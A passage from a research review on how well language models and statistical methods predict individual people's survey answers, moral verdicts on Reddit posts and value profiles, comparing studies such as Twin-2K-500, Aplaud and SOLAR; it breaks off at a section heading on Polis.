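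These scores are well above the overall average, but that may only be because most people condemn acts such as fare-dodging. Jiang and colleagues don't report separate scores on this topic for guessing the most common answer or for the neighbour method.

A few answers on a related subject can evidently help prediction more than dozens on an unrelated one. With only the person's 20 other answers on ethical values, GPT-4o reached 78.9%, slightly more than with 200 answers on all topics. It reached 74.1% with nine answers about religion, but only 64.8% with 41 answers about trust and membership of organizations.

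Personal answers helped on some topics but not others. GPT-4o's accuracy on economic values was 58.3% without them and 58.0% with them. On religion, it rose from 37.2% to 72.8%. The 37.2% was worse than random guessing, so GPT-4o's default guesses about religion must have been badly wrong for this sample, and part of the increase probably came from correcting them.

### Differences between world regions

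GPT-4o's accuracy varied much more between continents than between most other groups. The standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points across continents, compared with 2.3 across age groups and 0.5 between men and women. Llama 3.1 8B was most accurate for people in Oceania and least accurate for people in South America.

Everyone in the Oceania sample was from New Zealand, and their answers clustered on the same options more than answers elsewhere did, which makes them easier to predict by any method. Training text that represents some regions better than others may also contribute to the difference between regions.

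Training on survey answers helped most where the model had been weakest. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points in South America and 12.5 in Oceania, and the standard deviation across continents fell from 5.6 to 3.3. Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate model on each continent's data. These models usually did best or second best on their own continent, but a model trained on the whole world matched or beat them everywhere. Values must therefore correlate in similar enough ways across regions for answers from one region to help predict answers in another.

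### Newer models with only demographics

The models prompted in 2024 are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. They asked for a single answer in one prompt and a probability for each option in the other.

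The main baseline is a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer, built from half of the respondents and tested on people from the other half. For the World Values Survey, it predicts the most common answer among people of the same country, education and age group, or in the whole country if fewer than 20 people match.

| | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
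| Demographic table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, single answer | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single answer | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single answer | 49.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answer | 56.9% | 24.9% |

On the American survey, no prompted model beat the table, while logistic regression on the same demographics did, at 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, the prompted models were 13.9 to 21.8 points worse than the table. Asking Sonnet for probabilities reduced its deficit from 15.2 points to 11.1.

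The large deficits partly reflect the scoring. Most of the World Values Survey questions had a scale from 1 to 10, and near misses got no credit. That favors the table, which shows the number people choose most often. When Chen and colleagues instead measured the average distance from the true answer, the table's lead was much smaller. Llama 3.3 70B missed by 1.83 scale points and the table by 1.74.

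A more serious limit is that the prompts contained little information about each person. They gave five facts for the World Values Survey (age group, sex, education, country, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside) and seven for the American survey, including party and political views, but none of the person's other answers. The study is good evidence against simulating individuals from demographics, but it didn't test the same models with 200 of a person's answers or a long interview.

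The models also exaggerated how much demographics matter. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Sonnet exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily predict individuals better when it has only a few facts about them.

European data give a similar result, though with small, older models. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B twenty facts about each of thousands of people in 30 countries. The typical correlation across people within a country was at most 0.028, compared with 0.210 for a regression on five demographic variables. The models did poorly partly because most prompts gave a range of numbers without explaining what the ends meant. Explaining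 them raised the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on a subset of questions.

Adding the country's name did help Qwen rank countries by their average answers, but using similar cases again worked better. The average of neighbouring countries correlated 0.55 with a country's true average on a typical question, compared with 0.44 for Qwen, and its error was less than a third of Qwen's.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) covers six more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and 93,901 World Values Survey respondents, but only one question, about life satisfaction. The models' predictions varied much less than people's real answers.

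### A small adjustment for each person

Aplaud, the method that Li and colleagues developed, trains a language model on everyone's answers and then adjusts it slightly for each person. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by large tables of weights. For person u, Aplaud replaces such a table, W₀, with

W_u = W₀ + s · U(Σ + C_u)Vᵀ + α_u β_uᵀ

U, Σ and V come from training on everyone's answers. Vᵀ measures 64 features of the input, Σ sets the weight of each feature for people in general, and U converts the result into a change in the output. The constant s scales the whole adjustment.

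The personal part is C_u, a 64-by-64 table that changes how strongly the features count for a person and how they combine. The final term adds one more direction of change to capture anything about the person that the shared features miss. A variant called Aplaud+ compresses C_u further. Both versions use about 2% as many numbers per person as OPPU, an earlier method that trains a separate low-rank adjustment for each person.

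Li and colleagues tested this on five American surveys, using the 200 people with the most answers in each. Every model also received a written profile of the person. With Llama 2 7B as the underlying model, the accuracies were:

| Survey | Best model without personal adjustments | Aplaud+ | GPT-5 with five relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 67.1% | 68.3% | 63.8% |
| Trust in science | 77.8% | 79.7% | 70.0% |
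| Family and relationships | 57.7% | 63.8% | 61.7% |
| Economic inequality | 47.8% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| General Social Survey | 39.1% | 39.7% | 51.1% |

Personal adjustments therefore added about half a point to six points. Aplaud+ also beat OPPU by 1.8 to 4.3 points. The smaller gains could easily be due to chance, since the test used only a few answers per person. Li and colleagues tried several starting values for one setting and reported the best result, which may make the gains look larger than they are.

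The adjustments need a reasonable amount of data. In a test with another underlying model, Aplaud+ was about as accurate as the shared model when it used only a fifth of each person's training answers, and less accurate when it used a tenth.

All of these comparisons are with other language models. Ordinary matrix factorization can also be used on a survey that everyone completes, because hiding an answer creates a gap to fill, and a full table gives the model more data for filling it. The World Values Survey is nearly complete, and the neighbour method, which relies on the same kind of table, works well there. The four Pew Research Center surveys that Li and colleagues used were already incomplete, with between 24% and 56% of the answers missing even after they had removed people with too few answers.

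Factorization can't predict answers to a question that nobody in the training data answered. Li and colleagues write that they split the questions into training, validation and test sets, but it is unclear whether they hid the same questions for everyone. If they did, Aplaud would have a real advantage because it uses the questions' wording. If they hid different questions for different people, factorization would need little compute and could be a strong competitor. It could also learn from many more people, since 9,834 took the survey on family and relationships and Li and colleagues used only 200 of them.

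Aplaud is closely related to a factor model. U and V roughly correspond to loadings, and C_u corresponds to a person's scores. Li and colleagues describe the method as a form of Tucker factorization, which extends factor models from two-way tables to three-way ones.

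## The Twin-2K-500 panel: familiar and new questions

Twin-2K-500 is a public data set for building simulated respondents from people's answers to long questionnaires. Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions in four survey waves totaling about two and a half hours. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. Others measured reasoning ability, economic preferences and willingness to buy products at given prices, and 48 came from 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment. The 14 background questions included party and ideology, but little else in the survey was about politics.

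The simulated respondents looked accurate on the famous experiments, but when the people they simulated later answered new questions, the simulated answers barely distinguished one person from another.

### Famous experiments

In the first test, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's answers to the experiments and the pricing questions from the rest of their answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the retest figure, and reproduced about half of the experimental effects. The accuracy measure gives credit for near misses. Peng and colleagues point out that the test did not include a comparison with simulated respondents based only on demographics.

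The experiments are famous, so the model's training data probably described them. The model could then reproduce the usual result without any information about the people in the panel.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the test with six other models. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects. Some failures occurred because models answered too accurately. In one experiment, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate how many countries Africa has, and their estimates normally shift toward that number. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a vaccine scenario that tests whether people prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but five of the models refused it in only 0.2% to 9.4% of cases.

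### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues invited the panel back between April and June 2025 for 19 new studies on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury sweaters. They preregistered 164 outcomes. In total, 1,784 panel members took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1 received about 128,000 characters of earlier answers for each person and answered the same new questions.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Across-person correlation |
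|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Without any information about the person, the model achieved nearly nine-tenths of its gain in accuracy over random answers. Demographics added 0.012. Everything else people had revealed in two and a half hours added 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

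A model can seem accurate even when it can't tell people apart, as in this hypothetical experiment. Eight people rate a policy from 1 to 9. Four read version A of the question and four read version B.

| Person | Version | Real answer | Average for the version | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | A | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Chloe | A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | A | 7 | 4 | 5 |
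| Emil | B | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Farah | B | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Goran | B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Hana | B | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If we predict the version's average answer for everyone, the mean error is two points. The scale spans eight points, so the accuracy is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, about the same as GPT-4.1 achieved with 500 answers from each person.

The across-person correlation is a stricter test, but it can also reflect differences between versions of a question, since people in some of the studies saw different versions. The version averages correlate 0.41 with the real answers because people who read version B gave higher ratings. Such differences are also why GPT-4.1 scored 0.080 instead of zero when it had no information about anyone, and they may account for part of the 0.197.

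Even so, the personal information helped rank people. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and statistically significant for 97 after a strict correction for multiple tests. Each person answered the new questions only once, so the upper limit on these correlations is unknown. The limit was 0.74 for the policy questions that Lauderdale and colleagues analyzed.

The model sometimes made wrong predictions because of what it had learned from earlier research. In an organ donation experiment, it predicted the well-known result that people tend to stay with the default option, but the panel's members showed no such effect. In a newer experiment about green electricity, the panel's members did show a default effect, but the simulated respondents didn't.

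### Political and fairness questions

Performance on politics and fairness varied far more than the overall average suggests. The first six rows below come from a study of about 1,150 people's support for redistribution, which used questions modeled on the General Social Survey. The last row comes from a study in which 357 people judged a company's plan to advertise a snack either to everyone or only to women.

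| Question | Across-person correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government raise poor people's living standards? | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Would you pay higher taxes for everyone's health care? | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Does hard work or luck matter more for success? | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Do most people try to be fair? | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Can most people be trusted? | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| How much education did your father have? | 0.13 | 0.73 |
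| Is this advertising plan fair? | 0.13 | not given |

The two correlations above 0.6 are good even against the 0.74 benchmark. Both questions are closely related to party and ideology, and the model had that information about each person. It had no comparable information about people's fathers, and predicted "high school" for nearly everyone. Those predictions were still more accurate than the ones about trust, although the ones about trust better distinguished between people.

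In a third study, 400 people judged charges such as hotel resort fees. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fees' fairness 3.28 on average, and the simulated respondents rated it 3.27. But the real people's ratings varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.24 compared with 0.62.

In a fourth study, 799 people rated imaginary acquaintances who donated to one party, both parties or neither. On a nine-point scale, the real participants rated donors to their own party 0.60 points higher than non-donors, while the simulated respondents rated them 0.34 points lower than non-donors. The descriptions of the acquaintances explained 55% of the variation in the simulated ratings but only 18% in the real ones.

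Peng and colleagues report that correlations tended to be lower for political outcomes after they accounted for other features of the questions. This doesn't mean the model predicts political answers poorly in general, because they labeled only 12 outcomes as political, and fewer than half of the outcomes in the redistribution study had that label.

### Too similar, too stereotyped, and biased

Peng and colleagues identify several systematic distortions in the simulated answers. One is insufficient individuation, meaning the answers stay too close to what the model would produce without any personal information. In the advertising study, 63% of simulated respondents gave a fairness rating of exactly 7 out of 9, compared with 20% of real people. Simulated answers varied less than real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

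Low variation is a serious fault in a simulated population, but not necessarily in a set of best guesses about individuals. If predictions correlate 0.2 with real answers, the guesses with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation one fifth that of the answers. Judged by squared error, the differences the model predicted between people were often too large. In a study of workplace preferences, when two simulated answers differed by one point, the real answers differed by 0.11 to 0.68 points on average, depending on the question.

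Stereotyping means relying too heavily on group membership. In the fees study, people also rated their support for government regulation of pricing on a seven-point scale. With each step from "very liberal" toward "very conservative", support fell by 0.44 points among real people and by about 0.97 among simulated ones, taking real people as the regression's reference group. The simulated answers therefore made the disagreement between liberals and conservatives look about twice as large as it was.

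The third distortion is ideological bias in the simulated answers. People rated someone who donates to both parties to find common ground about the same as someone who doesn't donate at all. The simulated respondents rated the two-party donor 0.66 points higher. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms than real people. A campaign that tested a bipartisan message or a new technology on simulated voters could therefore overestimate its appeal.

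Predictions tended to be more accurate for people in the panel with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

### Right on average, wrong about individuals

A model can reproduce an experiment's result without predicting who differs from the average. In the invented experiment, the last column contains the real answers, shuffled within each version. The averages are still 4 and 6, so the shuffled answers reproduce the effect of the wording exactly, and their variation is also unchanged. But within each version, the shuffled answers have zero correlation with the real ones. Across all eight people the correlation is 0.17, entirely because of the difference between the versions.

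Wang and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting each version's average, separately for the real answers and the predictions, and correlating what remains. They applied the method to 12 of the panel's classic experiments, using the original GPT-4.1-mini predictions. One experiment tests whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The change in description shifted the real answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated ones by 0.94, a fairly good match, but the correlation after subtracting the averages was 0.003.

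The median over the experiments was 0.028. The highest value, 0.260, came from an experiment where the simulated average effect was wrong, at −0.04 standard deviations compared with 0.22 in the real answers. So getting the average right is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting individuals.

These correlations limit how many human participants the predictions could replace. With unlimited predictions, a correlation of ρ can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most ρ². Even a correlation of 0.260 allows a reduction of only 6.7%, equivalent to adding about 7% more participants. Wang and colleagues also imagined studies that had recruited only 90% of their planned participants. In 500 repetitions for each experiment, the predictions never made up for the missing 10%.

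Classic experiments may be an unfair test, because personality and demographics have little obvious connection to most of them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study in which 1,056 Democrats and Republicans had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. This time the models had relevant information, each person's party. With group averages removed, GPT-5.4 predicted individuals best of the six models, with an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

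GPT-5.4 improved far more on the averages. People overestimated the other side's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of these gaps were off by an average of 44.8 points and GPT-5.4's by 23.3. GPT-5.4's error is still large, but the improvement shows that a newer model can get much better at describing groups without getting much better at predicting their members.

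### Against simple statistics

Zhang and Ma compared their simulated respondents with random answers. On about half of the tasks, the across-person correlations were no higher than random answers could produce, and most were below 0.30. Correlations across each person's own answers were medium to large and clearly higher than the random baseline. But this is weak evidence of personalization, because predicting the popular answers for everyone is enough to score well.

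Zhang and Ma also tried using real answers from part of the panel to correct simulated answers to a personality test. A separate correction for each question nearly eliminated the errors in average trait scores but hardly changed the across-person correlations, which aren't affected by errors that are the same for everyone. Including demographics in the correction made no consistent difference either.

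As a harder baseline, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a statistical model that combines many small decision trees, on the 106 outcomes with the most participants. It had the same personal information as GPT-4.1, plus other people's answers to the new question. It matched GPT-4.1's across-person correlation when trained on about 180 people, and its accuracy when trained on about 75.

The language model is therefore useful for ranking people on a question that nobody has answered, where XGBoost can't make predictions. Once a few hundred people have answered, XGBoost is the better choice, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when trained on 650 people. This suggests that the earlier answers contain limited information about the new ones, although a better method or a larger sample might find more.

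### Why simulations based on interviews look better

Park and colleagues built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews, and these predicted people's General Social Survey answers roughly 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers on a retest. Much of the contrast between this result and the correlation of 0.197 comes from the measures. On its own first test, the questionnaire panel reached 87.7% of retest accuracy, so it looked just as good. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across each person's questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people. Zhang and Ma calculated both from the same predictions and got much higher values across questions, so the choice of measure alone can create a large gap.

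The measures probably don't explain everything. Wang and colleagues recount that in the interview study, the score was 74% of retest agreement with demographics alone and 86% with rich personal information. In the new studies on the questionnaire panel, such information barely raised accuracy.

Newer models don't seem to close the gap. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1. Nobody has repeated the test with the strongest models of late 2026.

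Changing the model's settings or prompt made little difference either. Turning off most of the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232, and replacing each person's full questionnaire answers with a summary a tenth as long worked about as well. All of the prompts drew on the same questionnaire, so these results can't show whether an interview would have revealed more about the same people.

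How closely the new questions relate to the known answers appears to matter. In one study, 1,323 people described their own style of thinking and then their employer's. The correlations were about 0.5 for the questions about themselves and 0.20 to 0.25 for the questions about their employer, which the original questionnaire hadn't covered. Zhang and Ma predicted personality scores nearly as well from the most relevant earlier answers as from all of them.

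The redistribution study is the most comparable to the interview study because its questions also came from the General Social Survey. Its six correlations average about 0.40, twice the average for all the new outcomes. The interview study's questions may therefore have been easier to predict, regardless of any advantage from using interviews.

The familiar questions could be easier to predict because they are closer to the information the model already has, or because people answer them more consistently. The evidence can't separate these explanations. For example, a person's view on redistribution is closely related to their party, but it is also probably more stable than their opinion of a snack advertisement. Asking the panel the new questions a second time would show how much of the difference in accuracy comes from unstable answers, and interviewing the same people would show what the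 questionnaire had missed.

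## Reddit users and text raters: predicting verdicts on written situations

On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, someone describes a conflict, such as asking a girlfriend to stay out of the apartment for poker night, and other users comment on who was in the wrong. Commenters mark their verdicts with standard abbreviations, which researchers usually reduce to "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Every post is a new question, unlike in a survey, where many people answer the same questions. The evidence about a commenter is mostly what they wrote under earlier posts.

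A table of users by posts would be almost empty. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2022) collected 66,603 verdicts on 52,075 different situations from 30 of the most active users, so most situations had a verdict from only one of the 30. A factor model has to infer the loadings of such situations from their text, as it does for unasked survey questions.

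This approach can work when the content is informative enough. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) fitted a factor-like model to people's ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Given 20 of a person's artwork ratings, the model's predictions had a correlation with their other ratings 0.09 higher than those of a model that ignored individual differences. The gain was just as large for artworks that were not in its training data. But the model transferred poorly to new jokes, the main text items in the data.

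### New people are easy, new situations are hard

Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, tested how much depends on having seen other people's verdicts. They used 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 Reddit users and trained models on the title of each post plus some information about the commenter. These are the accuracies:

| What was new in the test | Average of the user's other comments | User ID only | Always "acceptable" |
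|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination of user and situation | 86.1% | 85.1% | 70% |
| The users | 86.0% | 84.3% | 70% |
| The situations | 66.5% | 66.7% | 71% |

The ID model predicted new users' verdicts with 84.3% accuracy, even though an ID absent from the training data provides no information about the user. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from other people's verdicts on the same situations. On new situations, none of the five methods was more accurate than always predicting "acceptable".

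Scores on new situations were higher for conflicts within families than for those between strangers or co-workers. Plepi and colleagues conclude that personal information helps more when the relationship is close. But family conflicts could simply be easier to judge from the title, and ruling that out would require comparison with a model that has no information about the commenter.

### Why accuracy misleads

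Some users rarely condemn anyone. In a later data set by Lee and Goldwasser, two users together gave 3,251 "acceptable" verdicts and 269 "unacceptable" ones. A model that always predicts "acceptable" for these two is 92.4% accurate, but it misses every case they condemned.

Researchers therefore usually report macro F1. For each verdict, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that verdict that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds. The two combine as

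F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the two verdicts. For the two lenient users, the constant prediction has an F1 of 0.96 on "acceptable" and 0 on "unacceptable", so its macro F1 is 0.48, or 48 on the 100-point scale that these studies use. The measure gives the 269 condemnations as much weight as the 3,251 acquittals. By this measure, the models of Plepi and colleagues did slightly better than the baseline on new situations, at 53 to 56 compared with 50.

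### From past comments to value conflicts

In a 2022 study, Lee and Goldwasser tried to represent each user's "subjective ground", or the principles behind their judgments. They sorted situations into 20 topics and, for each user, kept the six comments per topic with the most moral vocabulary, 120 in all. Their model learned which comments mattered for a given situation and then used them to weigh rules of thumb, such as "It is okay to not want to randomly make new friends."

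Random prediction scored a macro F1 of 48.8. Classifiers trained separately on each user's verdicts, with only the situation as input, scored 58.6. The full model scored 61.1, and a variant with random numbers in place of the user's comments scored 59.2, so the comments added only about two points.

Their next system, SOLAR, looks for conflicts between values instead of similar topics. Lee and Goldwasser (2025), in *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, tested it on the eight most active users, who had given 18,669 verdicts. It works in three steps:

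1. A language model reads each old post and the user's comment, and records which values were in conflict and which one the user favored.
2. For a new situation, the system identifies the conflicting values and retrieves the five most relevant conflicts from the user's history.
3. GPT-4o reads these examples and predicts the verdict.

A post about refusing to pay for a daughter's wedding might therefore retrieve comments about money or family obligations, even if those comments didn't involve a wedding. In the recorded conflicts, one user put personal boundaries above social expectations 90% of the time, while another did so 45% of the time.

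The table gives macro F1 for GPT-4o with different examples in the prompt. Controversial situations are those where fewer than 70% of commenters agreed on a verdict.

| Examples in the prompt | All eight users | The two lenient users | Controversial situations, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users' random comments | 72.2 | 64.5 | 52.7 |
| The user's random comments | 75.0 | 73.3 | 55.4 |
| The user's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 72.9 | 55.7 |
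| The same, chosen to include both verdicts | 77.4 | 74.4 | 57.5 |
| SOLAR | 78.1 | 73.1 | 60.6 |

GPT-4o scored 72.2 without any relevant information about the user, probably because its judgments resemble most people's when a case is clear. The best of the small models trained separately on each user scored 70.9. Replacing strangers' comments with the user's own added about three points, and choosing relevant ones added up to three more.

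For the two lenient users, random comments worked as well as SOLAR, perhaps mainly because they showed how rarely those users condemn anyone. SOLAR's clearest advantage over the other prompts was on controversial situations, but even there a small model trained on each user's verdicts scored 60.0. With only eight users, a lead of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

Two other things make the scores hard to interpret. The posts date from 2014 to June 2023, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training along with their verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models' own verdicts on this forum's posts, uses ones from early 2025 to reduce this problem. The comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts the other commenters' majority verdict. The results of Plepi and colleagues suggest that such a baseline would be strong. GPT-4o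 is also an old model, and newer ones might do better in any row of the table.

### Who comments, and how often

Reddit users choose which posts to judge, so their held-out verdicts cover only situations they cared enough about to comment on. A model that predicts those verdicts well might do worse on posts the users would have skipped.

Users can also see other people's verdicts. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) assumes that people who comment more than eighteen hours after a post appears have almost certainly seen the majority verdict. If a user tends to go along with the majority, a model could predict their verdicts well while capturing little about their values. A model of the commenter alone would also miss any effect of the relationship between commenter and poster. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment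 and Empathy* (2026) studies how verdicts depend on the social groups of both.

The amount of data per person varies widely. Plepi and colleagues started from a collection of 104,000 commenters, only 13,000 of whom had given more than five verdicts. Each of the eight users in the SOLAR study had given at least 1,782. Among the 13,000, verdicts on new situations were somewhat easier to predict for people with more training data, with a correlation of about 0.2 between the amount of data and average accuracy. Results for the most active users are therefore a poor guide to people who have given only a few verdicts.

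None of these studies asked users to judge the same post twice, so nobody knows how much of the prediction error comes from inconsistency in people's judgments, which was considerable in the kidney studies. Lee and Goldwasser found that similar values tended to win or lose conflicts together, which is some evidence of order in users' preferences but doesn't show that they would repeat their verdicts.

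### Compressing a person into a description

SOLAR searches a user's history for every new prediction. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead summarized each person once. They used one language model, the encoder, to list values that could explain some of the person's ratings. Another model, the decoder, predicted the person's other ratings from that list alone. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

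They measured the usable information in a profile by how much it improved the decoder's probabilities. The loss on one rating is −log(p), where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. The usable information is the average loss without any information about the person minus the average loss with it. On an American opinion survey, the loss was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with the profile, and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's actual answers. The share of information that the profile kept is

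(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.117 / 0.158 = 74%

These are the accuracies on the four large data sets, using profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| What people rated | No information | Demographics | Written profile | Actual ratings | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
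| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| Morality of actions (ValuePrism) | 59.2% | none | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

In the ValuePrism result, which looks the most relevant to moral judgment, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person. The ratings record whether an action is moral from that point of view. It is much easier to identify one such rater from its ratings, such as the duty to keep promises, than to describe a person who cares about many things. The other rows are better evidence about people, and in those rows the profile added four to eight points.

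Demographics did slightly better than profiles on the survey, because party and ideology predict political opinions well. For hate speech and toxicity, demographics were nearly useless. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) also found that when models were told to rate abusive text as a described person would, they used the demographic details selectively and gave ratings that tended toward the aggregate view.

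The share of information kept also depends on the model that writes the profile. On the toxicity ratings, predictions based on profiles from two smaller models were worse than predictions made with no information. The 74% is a share of what this decoder could extract from the ratings, not of everything there is to know about the person.

### A written profile or a row of scores

A factor model also summarizes a person, but in numbers, such as Ana's scores of (1, −0.5), which can't be interpreted without the loadings. A profile might instead contain "Belief in personal responsibility for emotional reactions", which Ana can read and dispute.

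Sorensen and colleagues checked that a profile's wording affects predictions sensibly. They gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities, and it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had picked profiles whose predictions differed most, so the task was fairly easy. The test also doesn't show whether a profile is true of the person. The encoder's instructions allow speculation as long as the list is exhaustive, and different values can lead to the same ratings. A profile may therefore attribute beliefs to Ana that she doesn't hold, or reveal some she would prefer to keep private.

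Ana could correct a profile by deleting a line. Changing a factor score is much less precise, because it alters the prediction for every question that loads on that factor. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles, but they leave to future work whether people feel their profiles represent them well. Whether such edits would make predictions more accurate is also unknown.

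Numerical vectors seem to preserve more detail than written profiles. In music recommendation, *Textual User Taste* (2026) found that vectors learned from listening behavior predicted future tracks better than written taste profiles, and that using both worked best. The written profiles did contain personal information, since a language model made worse predictions with another user's profile than with none. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) tries to combine the strengths of both by rewarding a language model for writing profiles that work well with a numerical model.

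A profile keeps more of the relevant information if the system writes it for the specific question. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) generates such profiles from Reddit users' past posts to predict whether a comment will change someone's view, which is a different task from predicting moral judgments. It finds that the useful characteristics vary from post to post.

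Some tasks require little personal detail. Sorensen and colleagues also assigned each person to whichever of eight ready-made profiles best predicted their known ratings. This kept 77% of the information on the survey and 93% on toxicity, compared with 74% and 71% for individual profiles. On hate speech it kept only 46%. The study doesn't include an ordinary factor model, which would have been a natural comparison on the survey and toxicity data because raters had all judged the same items.

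*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes each of 959 Americans by 19 scores from a 57-item questionnaire, adjusted for how strongly the person endorses values in general. People can understand scores on named values, but a fixed list may be too coarse for everyday conflicts. When SOLAR used a standard list of ten basic values, its macro F1 fell from 78.1 to 75.8, below what GPT-4o scored when shown the user's comments on similar situations.

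### Choices in six languages

UniMoral lets researchers compare these kinds of description on moral dilemmas. For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) asked speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to choose between two actions in each dilemma. Some dilemmas came from psychology tests and others from Reddit. Each person judged seven or thirty dilemmas, and three people in each language judged each dilemma. Participants also completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values and described themselves in their own words.

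Three small language models then predicted the choices from one kind of information at a time. The table averages their published weighted F1 scores over the six languages. Weighted F1 counts each option in proportion to how often people chose it. Guessing scores about 50.

| Information about the person | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 56.8 | 63.6 | 50.1 |
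| Moral questionnaire | 57.9 | 60.0 | 53.1 |
| Cultural questionnaire | 57.7 | 58.0 | 49.8 |
| Past choices | 57.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |

Llama did best with self-descriptions, but the other two models did slightly better with the moral questionnaire. Kumar and Jurgens found that, averaged over models and languages, no kind of information gave results significantly different from chance. The best score in each language ranged from 61.8 in Arabic to 66.4 in English. Personal information may have contributed little even to these scores, because the study did not test the models without it. If most people prefer the same action in a dilemma, a model could score above 50 by choosing the popular one.

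The cultural questionnaire was designed to compare societies, so it may not capture differences between individuals well. The models were small even for 2025, and larger ones might use the same information better.

Richer evidence about how someone reasons may help more than questionnaire scores do. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game and kept diaries about their decisions. A GPT model that interpreted this material as an anthropologist would predicted 81% of their choices in new moral scenarios, while two other versions of the system predicted 51% and 68%.

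## Filling in the views of absent people: missing votes and patients' wishes

In the studies so far, researchers tested models by hiding answers they already had. In value imputation, the answer is missing, and somebody uses the model's prediction as if the person had given it. Online consultations do this with votes participants never cast, and medical ethicists have proposed doing it for patients who can no longer say what treatment they want.

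In these consultations, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, but nobody has time to read them all. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) analyses several consultations, including one on the future of Europe in which 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 statements. That is about 16 votes per person, which leaves 99.6% of the table of people and statements empty.

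### How Polis handles missing votes

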